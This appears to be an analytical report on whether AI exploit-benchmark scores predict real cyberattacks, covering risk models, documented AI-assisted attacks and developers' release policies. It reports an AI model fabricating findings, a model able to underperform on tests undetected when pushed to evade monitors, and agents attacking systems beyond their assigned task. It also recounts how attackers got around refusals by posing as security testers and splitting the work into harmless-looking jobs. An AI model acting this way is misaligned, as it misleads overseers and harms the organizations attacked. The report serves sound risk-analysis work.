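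That range is wide mostly because two groups, which discussed the tasks separately, disagreed. On the fourth task, which took humans about four hours, the remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 percent, while both remaining experts in the other group gave 33 percent. The first group reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The second saw CTF tasks as neat, isolated puzzles, unlike the messy work of building malware for a real network, and thought few criminals could use a model well.

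Both groups had the same information about the tasks but disagreed about whether success in a test carries over to real attacks. More CTF results wouldn't have settled that, but the cyber range results of 2026 favor the first group, because models can now link many steps across a network without a person planning them.

The workshop was a very small pilot. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two from the analysis because they had misunderstood the exercise. The experts spent only 15 minutes on each task. Some felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks kept getting harder.

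### From a benchmark to dollars

The same research group then tried to model whole attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from an amateur, who diverts invoice payments by phishing, to a leading state agency, which steals secrets. In the only scenario they published in full, ransomware gangs of about ten people exploit flaws in public web applications to attack companies with 75 to 250 employees.

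The researchers first estimated the losses without AI. Using industry reports and a security expert's review, they gave each stage of the attack a chance of success, such as 60 percent for getting in and 70 percent for gaining higher permissions. Multiplying the chances for all the stages gives a 6.4 percent chance that an attack succeeds. They assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year, and a loss of about $0.8 million per success, mostly recovery costs. This gives expected losses of about $102 million a year.

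The paper then ties each uncertain number to a benchmark. It links the chance of breaking in to BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards, because some of the benchmark's tasks are similar to breaking in. Other links are much weaker. The paper ties the size of the ransom to Cybench, but concedes that both benchmarks may have little to do with it.

Experts then estimated how each number would change for models of different ability. The table shows the most likely values for a few of them. The "Late 2025" column is for a model that solves 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, and the last column is for a model that solves everything in both.

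| | Without AI | Late 2025 | Both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of gaining higher permissions | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attacks per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |

Between the last two columns, the BountyBench score rises eightfold while the chance of getting in rises by about a sixth. The gangs could already get into most of these companies, so that chance couldn't rise much further.

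Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough estimate of the total, but it suggests where the added risk comes from. With a model that solves both benchmarks, gangs would make about 2.2 times as many attacks as they would with no AI, and each attack would be about 2.2 times as likely to succeed. An exploit test is evidence about part of the increase in the success rate. The increase in the number of attacks depends on how many people become criminals and how often they attack.

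The last step is a simulation that draws values from the experts' ranges 100,000 times, which gives a spread of possible losses:

| Yearly losses in this scenario | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Both benchmarks solved | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss nearly doubles from one row to the next, but within each row the high estimate is roughly 100 to 200 times the low one. Nobody could set an insurance premium with that. The increase may be better known than the totals, because some of the uncertainty, such as the number of gangs, affects both rows in the same way. (The $102 million without AI comes from simple multiplication and not from the simulation, so its closeness to $103 million doesn't mean that AI made no difference.)

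To produce the estimates in both tables for models with AI, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds. Nine human experts who worked on the same scenario expected a much larger increase in losses, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. The gap came from open-ended quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower.

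The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates. AI raised the expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would slow skilled attackers down, but the drop is also partly an artifact. They gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

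The largest estimated increase with 2025 models was for amateur phishing. Neither benchmark has phishing tasks, so the experts were treating skill at CTFs and exploits as a sign of general ability. That may be reasonable, but it means the estimate depends more on the experts' beliefs about the model than on what the benchmarks measured.

The risk models also assume that attackers get around all safeguards and that defenders don't improve, which raises their estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that other experts can identify which ones they think are wrong. Experts are more likely to make progress arguing about whether AI would produce 12 new gangs or 200 than about whether a model is "high risk."

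### Language models as the experts

If language models could reliably simulate experts, a risk model could be updated whenever a new AI model came out, without months of work with a human panel. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested how reliable such simulated experts are. The Delphi method collects estimates from experts separately, shows everyone an anonymous summary of the arguments, and lets them revise their estimates. In this study, a language model played all five experts and the organizer.

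In the first test, Lorenz and Fritz hid some of the results of three security benchmarks and asked the panel to predict them from the rest. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 in every role, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, far lower than from guessing the average. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the predictions became nearly worthless, so the panel was using real knowledge about those systems. But the ranges that the simulated experts gave were too narrow, containing the true value between 39 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

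For the second test, the researchers repeated the malware workshop. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups were 16.6 points apart. Opus 4.1's risk estimates were higher still. GPT-5.1's close agreement with one group doesn't show that the group was right.

Five simulated experts played by the same model don't give five independent opinions. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different characters played by the same model ended up only 0.5 points apart after discussion, while the same character played by different models stayed 4.4 points apart. Comparing several companies' models therefore shows the uncertainty better than adding characters.

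A big practical advantage of a simulated panel is that researchers can find out why it gave a strange answer and ask again. In the ransomware scenario, the briefing said that 30 percent of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human experts' typical answer.

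None of this tests the most important step in estimating risk, which is working out how a benchmark score relates to successful crimes. Predicting one benchmark score from others requires knowledge of benchmarks, but not of that relationship. There are no known correct answers against which to check estimates of the relationship, and agreement with human experts can't replace them because the experts were guessing too. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their evidence is only partial for this reason.

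The estimate without AI is easier to check. Murray and colleagues scaled up their scenario's ransom income to the whole ransomware business and got about $600 million a year. That is close, for such a rough calculation, to the $813 million that victims paid in 2024 according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. The part that AI adds can't be checked this way, because we would need to know what losses would have been without AI. But some of the predictions behind it, such as more gangs or more attacks per gang, concern things that investigators already try to count. If those counts don't rise while models keep solving every benchmark, the estimates are too high.

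## What have attackers achieved with AI so far?

Exploit scores are supposed to predict real attacks. Since November 2025, Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of attackers using AI for much of their work, sometimes including the exploitation. These attackers stole a lot of data, but they got in more often with stolen passwords and phishing than with new exploits.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

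In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

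The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, from mapping networks and writing exploits to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, when to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked on getting into a network for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit.

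The 80 to 90 percent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much of the success was due to Claude. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of these organizations without AI, though perhaps not into so many at once.

Exploits helped the group get in, but advanced exploit development played little part. The group relied mostly on free hacking tools, and Anthropic attributes the results to how well the AI coordinated them. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small company until April 2026, seven months after this campaign. Tests of models working alone would therefore have understated what a skilled group could already do with AI by stepping in at a few important moments.

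Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Exploit scores don't measure this extra work.

The group stole account details and company data, and apparently handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The harm is hard to quantify, and Anthropic doesn't estimate the losses.

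### A zero-day caught before mass use

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first time the group found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals were planning to use the exploit on many victims at once. Google's researchers found it before the planned attack and told the software's vendor. They think this may have prevented the attack, and there are no known victims.

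The exploit bypasses two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers. It works only for someone who already has a valid username and password. If the clinic used this tool, the attack would require both the exploit and a stolen administrator's password.

The flaw was a logic error. The programmers had built in an exception that contradicted their own login rules. Fuzzers tend to miss such flaws because nothing crashes. Language models are better at spotting them because they can work out what the programmers intended. ExploitBench uses memory bugs, which are quite different, so its scores are only indirect evidence of how well a model would do with a flaw like this.

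The exploit code had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and an invented CVSS score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit and weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, although Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that AI helped with both. The group doesn't believe the criminals used Google's own Gemini, and Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google thinks they are unlikely to have used Claude Mythos either. The criminals may therefore have used a model with a much lower exploit score than Mythos.

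### Exploits made from patches

Google's November 2026 report describes an operation that closely resembles an exploit test. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that researchers found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system connected to several AI models. When the makers of popular web applications announce a patch, the system compares the old code with the new, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. Xiao and colleagues gave models nearly the same task with Firefox patches, but nobody used the resulting exploits against a victim.

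The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google inferred the hackers' language from comments in the code and didn't name a group. Neither Riley nor Otto says how many victims there were or how many exploits worked.

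Otto describes the operation as an attack that AI ran from start to finish. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, describes it more narrowly as the first known case of attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. The narrower description fits the evidence better. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from break-ins that didn't involve exploit_agent. One of the files also has a comment describing the system as a "pilot."

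A campaign against PaperCut, which makes print management software, may have done more damage. Attackers were already exploiting two zero-days in PaperCut's servers in late August. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. The campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organizations, and its attackers probably used language models to write their exploits, Riley reports. In one network, they gained control of the main administrator account within minutes.

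If that is right, the PaperCut attacks are the clearest case so far of AI-written exploits producing many victims. But some of those organizations might have been compromised anyway, since public exploit code often appeared within days of a flaw's disclosure even before AI.

### Attacks that exploit tests don't measure

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four of them.

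| Attacker | Main ways in | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | Phishing and stolen passwords | Email from at least eight organizations; over 300,000 national identity records |
| Affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | Mostly stolen passwords and access keys | Over a terabyte of data from one company; data on about 200 customers of another |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Exploits, weak passwords and exposed systems | Student data from an education company; citizen records from a government agency |
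| One French-speaking political activist | A new exploit and exposed systems | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen passwords or keys. In one, the attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Access tokens let a user into an account without a password. A model could become much better at this kind of theft without scoring higher on ExploitGym.

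Exploits did matter in some of these operations. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a flaw in a software company's product to reach the data of thousands of its customers. The activist used Claude to help develop an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw, which gave administrator access to at least four websites. Exploit tests are meant to warn about this kind of case, in which a single person has a new exploit. The Chinese-speaking group's automated search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, but Anthropic doesn't link any of the group's confirmed breaches to them.

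More AI autonomy didn't reliably mean more harm. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. According to CSIS, the operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies also ran each stage of the attack, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to speed up the work.

Attackers also use AI for crimes that need no exploit. CSIS cites a Microsoft finding that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. North Korean workers have used AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and hold three or four remote jobs at once. CSIS links these schemes to about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but that estimate appears to cover all North Korean cryptocurrency theft that year, most of it from hacking.

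Attackers also commonly use AI to write malware. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). AI-written malware can be faulty, though. CSIS mentions two kinds of ransomware with the same encryption flaws, which came from AI-generated templates.

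Google's September 2026 report describes a case of AI agents stealing passwords in bulk. Attackers took over a cloud system and used agents to plan, build and carry out the theft in under six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

Exploit scores may still be a rough guide to some of these risks, because a model that is good at exploits is usually good at other technical work. But recorded misuse so far doesn't match the ranking by exploit score. Every cyber operation in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, which are among its most capable models, probably because of restricted access and stronger safeguards. These controls can matter more than a large difference in exploit skill.

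### Who reports the attacks

Most of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in how people see it. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) announces Google's November findings and also promotes a Google security product. Anthropic sells Claude as a tool for defenders, and benefits if people believe that its models are powerful and its safeguards work.

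An AI company may also want to play down crimes committed with its products. Some details are more credible because they don't help the company that published them. Anthropic admitted that Claude fabricated results and that attackers talked it into helping them. Google reported hundreds of supposed exploits for two newly patched flaws in October, many of them probably AI-generated, but said most didn't work, which makes the threat look smaller.

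The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable cases, not typical misuse, so they don't measure how often AI attacks succeed. Each company sees only part of what happens. Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude, but not how criminals use models on their own computers. Google's researchers learned about exploit_agent from a server that its operator had left exposed, and they recognized the May exploit as AI-written from comments that a more careful criminal would have deleted.

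### No visible catastrophe after GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, although it scored about as well on AISI's expert tasks as the restricted Mythos Preview. No known catastrophe has followed in the about seven months since. This may mean that the scores exaggerate the danger.

Mythos Preview achieved code execution on far more of ExploitBench's bugs than GPT-5.5 did, so the two models were less alike than this argument requires. A quiet period after GPT-5.5's release is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards.

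The quiet period since GPT-5.5's release is strong evidence against predictions of immediate disaster but hardly any evidence against more moderate ones. Suppose someone thinks the scores are equally likely to be accurate or exaggerated. To use invented numbers, they believe the release had a 20 percent chance of causing a visible catastrophe within seven months if the scores are accurate, and a 2 percent chance if the scores are exaggerated. Seven months without a catastrophe should then raise their confidence that the scores are exaggerated from 50 to only 55 percent. If they had believed that accurate scores meant a 90 percent chance of catastrophe, their confidence should rise from 50 to 91 percent.

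A moderate increase in crime also wouldn't look like a catastrophe. If AI nearly doubled the yearly losses from one kind of ransomware attack, as in Murray and colleagues' scenario, the extra losses would be spread over many companies and could easily go unnoticed.

There are several other reasons why a dangerous ability might not have led to visible harm yet:

- **Delay.** Attackers need time to build tools around a model, and investigators need time to find them. In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking tool that attackers had been using since at least August, Markovic reports. Some of this autumn's attacks will probably become public only next year.
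- **Safeguards.** Public users of GPT-5.5 face restrictions that testers often switch off. But safeguards may only slow down a determined attacker. In the Mexican case, the operator went from Claude's refusal to a live attack in 40 minutes.
- **Patching.** Defenders have used the same kind of models to find and fix flaws, which may have removed some of the best targets.
- **Undetected use.** Spies try to stay hidden, and an exploit doesn't necessarily show whether a person or a model wrote it.

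The skeptics' best explanation is that attackers don't need the new ability. In *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are several years old. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, nearly three times the monthly average for 2025, so Sanabria's mid-September observation that zero-day use had not increased now looks out of date. However, the count doesn't show how many of those zero-days attackers found with AI. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them.

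If safeguards prevented the harm, exploit scores accurately reflected the danger of an unrestricted model. If attackers had no use for the ability, the scores overstated the risk even though they measured the ability correctly. The absence of a catastrophe can't show which explanation is true, but it does show that a lack of exploit skill wasn't the only thing preventing criminals from causing one.

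### Do the first autonomous attacks prove the scores right?

The exploit_agent server shows that attackers can use AI on real websites to do what models do in n-day tests. The timing also fits, since test scores jumped in the spring of 2026, before Google saw attackers using a fully autonomous system on real targets. Google still hadn't seen this in September, as Riley notes, but had by November.

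But a first case would be likely even if such systems rarely worked. Suppose 1,000 criminals each try to build one, with a 0.5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99 percent. If each had a 5 percent chance, it would be almost 100 percent. One successful system is therefore weak evidence for either success rate over the other, although the higher rate implies ten times as many successful systems.

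The attack also provides little evidence about what the highest scores mean. Web applications can be much easier to exploit than a browser with its defenses on, as the saturated scores on CVE-Bench suggest. A model far below the top of ExploitBench might have been good enough for exploit_agent. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign succeeded with a model much weaker than today's best. Real attacks may therefore become possible at fairly low scores, and beyond that point access, safeguards and the attackers' own plans may matter more than higher scores.

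Google's researchers found that the new automated tools work faster but leave traces that make them easier to detect.

Better evidence would include how many patches these systems turn into working exploits, how many organizations they break into, and what the victims lose. The PaperCut campaign comes closest to providing this evidence, with hundreds of victims within days of disclosure, but AI's role in it is still inferred.

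## How do developers and governments act on exploit scores?

Developers have to decide who may use a model before there are any records of real attacks made with it. Most large developers have published frameworks that describe which abilities call for precautions. Exploit tests supply much of the evidence for these decisions, and misreading a score can expose many organizations to attack or keep a useful tool from defenders.

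### Developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber ability. The current version is from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI then requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Strong safeguards before release |
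| Critical | Without human help, develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

Neither definition includes a benchmark score. OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest a model has reached a level. A group of the company's leaders then weighs all the evidence and can ask for more, such as trials run by human experts.

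Under its framework, OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause "severe harm," which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues modeled, the most likely yearly loss was $196 million, even with a model that solved both benchmarks. A model could cause a lot of ordinary crime and still fall far short of OpenAI's definition, although the company says its safeguards cover lesser harms too.

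Anthropic relies more on written argument. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has the company write Risk Reports and sets rules for outside review of them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, instead defined capability levels and the protections each one required. The 2025 versions had formal thresholds for biological weapons and AI research but not for cyberattacks, which the company only committed to keep investigating.

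Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber level if its help to attackers ("uplift") is enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Of the three definitions, this is the closest to the risk equation, but it is also the hardest to test because no benchmark measures expected harm. The company runs early-warning tests, with alert levels that a model should trigger before it becomes that dangerous.

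According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Governments also want their own tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that US agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. The co-founder of one security firm told Axios that the firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Secret tests are less likely to end up in a model's training data, but outsiders can't check how good they are.

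### A numeric line on Cybench

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) proposes an exact cutoff. It gives each model a safety score, which is 1 minus the share of Cybench's 40 CTF tasks that the model solves. A model that solves at least 17 tasks scores below 0.6, which puts it in a "yellow zone" where the developer should add protections before release. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten, the most of the 18 models in the report.

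Anyone can check whether a model has crossed such a line, and a developer can't explain away the result. But the result depends on the setup. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 22.5 percent of the tasks in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, which limited each run to 30 messages and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It solved 35 percent with the CyAgent scaffold that Lin and colleagues used. The test also has only 40 tasks. If they are a random sample of similar tasks, a model that solves 16 could have a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 55 percent.

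The bigger problem is that leading models now score close to the maximum on Cybench, so the Cybench threshold no longer separates one from another. Shanghai AI Lab intended the threshold only as an early warning. The lab wants realistic simulations and expert judgment, as well as automated scores, to determine whether an AI system has reached its "red line," the point at which the system could cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks.

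### Judgment in Amazon's and Meta's reports

Amazon and Meta have used several kinds of evidence to argue that a model was safe to release. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) combined security quizzes and 40 CTF tasks with trials in which Amazon's security staff tried to get the model to write malware and find zero-days. The model scored higher than its predecessor on the quizzes but solved no more CTF tasks.

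Some of the model's failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability. In one task, the model worked out how to build the exploit, but Amazon's content filters stopped it before it could write the code. The filters worked, but the result doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past them. Krishna and colleagues also scored each task on a single response, while an attacker can keep trying.

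Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a small coding model that Meta planned to release for anyone to download. Meta gave the model ten tries at each task and compared it with three models already free to download.

| Test | Meta's model | The three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | 10 | 7 to 11 |
| Practice machines fully taken over (10) | 0 | 0 |
| Exploits for compiled programs (12) | 1 | 1 or 2 |

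Meta concluded that the release would add little risk, because attackers could already get models that were as good. Comparing the model with existing ones is more robust than relying on an absolute score, since a poor scaffold would lower the scores of all four models. But the comparison doesn't show whether the existing models are safe. Meta acknowledges that it gave the models only basic tools, had no realistic corporate network to test them on, and didn't test whether a malicious user could retrain the model to be more dangerous.

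### Ruling out danger and triggering precautions

Amazon and Meta used low scores to argue that a model wasn't dangerous, while OpenAI has used high scores to trigger precautions. OpenAI's scores on a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks rose from 27 percent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity risk.

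A failure is good evidence of safety only if the testers did everything they could to help the model succeed. Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. On one biology test, OpenAI uses 80 percent as a warning level. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, but 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. A model may also fail on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being caught.

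The test also has to be no harder than the attack people are worried about, because a model that can't break into a bank may still be able to break into a clinic.

Triggering precautions takes less evidence. If the success check is sound, one success proves that the model can do the task at least some of the time, and failures on other tasks don't change that.

An example with invented numbers shows how costly each kind of error can be. Suppose a fifth of new models are dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one without restrictions causes $2 billion in losses. Restricting a model prevents those losses but costs $100 million, because customers and defenders lose access. Restriction is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5 percent. The developer can choose among three tests:

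| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 70% | 5% | 7% | 78% |
| Thorough | 95% | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| Thorough but too easy | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |

Failing the rushed test doesn't justify releasing a model, because the expected loss from release is still $146 million, more than the cost of restriction. If the model fails the thorough test, the expected loss is $26 million, which is less than the cost of restriction, so the developer can release it. Passing any of the tests justifies restriction, even the test that half of all harmless models pass.

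An easy test is useful for ruling out danger but gives many false alarms. Whether to restrict a model also depends on what restriction costs. If it cost $1 billion, restriction would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger were above 50 percent, and the model's passing the easy test would no longer be enough to justify it.

### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, without waiting for evidence of attacks. It gave the model to selected organizations to secure their software. In Epoch AI's later review, the evidence on exploit development supports this decision more than the evidence on finding flaws. About two months later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Its safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5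 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. The two models scored similarly on AISI's expert tasks, but their ExploitBench results were a reason to treat them so differently.

OpenAI began taking precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it was sure how capable the model was. On August 7, after a few days of tests, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, and it released Astra two days later.

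The evidence was strong but narrower than the definition, which requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts supervised tests on one browser and one operating system. Astra developed the browser exploit and, in less than 12 hours, another that gives an ordinary user full control of a computer running the operating system. In Irregular's tests, however, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

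That negative result is weak evidence against the rating, because if those seven challenges are a random sample of similar targets, Astra could still succeed on about a third of such targets. The other half of the definition covers attacks that a model plans from a goal alone. On that half, the rating was later supported by AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical.

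The rating changed the conditions of Astra's release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI had to judge whether its safeguards were strong enough, which an exploit score doesn't measure. Their strength depends on how well the model refuses harmful requests, how quickly monitors notice misuse, and who gets access.

### Scores with safeguards off

The Zero Energy results in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) come from models with their safeguards off, not the public versions. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results for Astra apply to the version offered to customers in Daybreak Blue, its program for defenders, not the default version.

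An ordinary user's chance of a successful attack is the chance of getting past the safeguards multiplied by the model's chance of success after that. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. At Astra's refusal rate, a model with perfect exploit skills would help with 8.5 percent of such requests.

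If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attackers would also face filters and account monitoring, which could stop them before the tenth attempt. But attackers may later find jailbreaks that work better than the ones used in a test.

Testing without safeguards is still the right way to decide how strong the safeguards need to be. It is also directly relevant to the risks from a stolen model, an employee with internal access, and a model that attacks systems on its own.

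### Open weights

The distinction between a model and its deployment mostly disappears when a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it, ban users or withdraw it. AISI says users can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again a few times.

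An open model's score with safeguards off is a fair measure of what people can do with the model. The score may even be too low, because users can retrain the model for hacking.

Open models also limit how long restricting a closed model can help. In AISI's tests, the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If Mythos Preview's lead were typical, open models would have caught up between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate can't predict the actual date, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Even a few months' delay gives defenders time to find and patch flaws.

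The Chinese developer Moonshot tried a safeguard that is harder to remove. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it took cyberattack material out of the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept more than four-fifths of its gain over that model.

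How much protection filtering adds depends on the attack. Suppose the scores are success rates for each step, and the steps are independent. An attacker who can try a step twice succeeds 96 percent of the time with the filtered model, so the filtering hardly matters. But if an attack has ten steps and a single failure gives the attacker away, filtering cuts the chance of finishing by about two-thirds, from 37 to 12 percent.

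Moonshot published the weights in November, so users can also try to put the missing knowledge back. A better test of the safeguard would measure how much data and money it takes to retrain the model to 90.5 percent. If that costs a few hundred dollars, the filtering protects only against people who don't try to retrain the model.

### Acting before harm is visible

The best argument for acting on capability alone is that evidence of harm can arrive months late, or never. Precautions on a closed model are also easy to reverse. Anthropic and OpenAI could widen access once they had better safeguards, but a developer can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

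A capable model can also do harm without any criminal involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a benchmark, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It then built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. The risk of this kind of accident depends on a model's exploit skill and behavior, not on whether attackers want new exploits.

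The first argument against early action is that it hinders defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced defensive work. The clinic's software vendor is unlikely to be in such a group, though it may need the help more than a large technology company does.

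Restrictions may also miss the people they are aimed at. Recorded attackers have mostly not used the highest-scoring models, and those who lose access to one can switch to an open model. Competition can also weaken precautions. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

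The case for early action is stronger when the precaution is temporary and the alternative is permanent. A high exploit score seems enough to justify limiting access to a model for a few months while defenders patch their systems. Publishing the weights of a model with the same score, which can't be undone, calls for much better evidence that it is safe, including results from attempts to retrain it for attacks. Keeping defenders away from a model for years would also need further evidence, such as a rise in break-ins that investigators can trace to models of similar ability.
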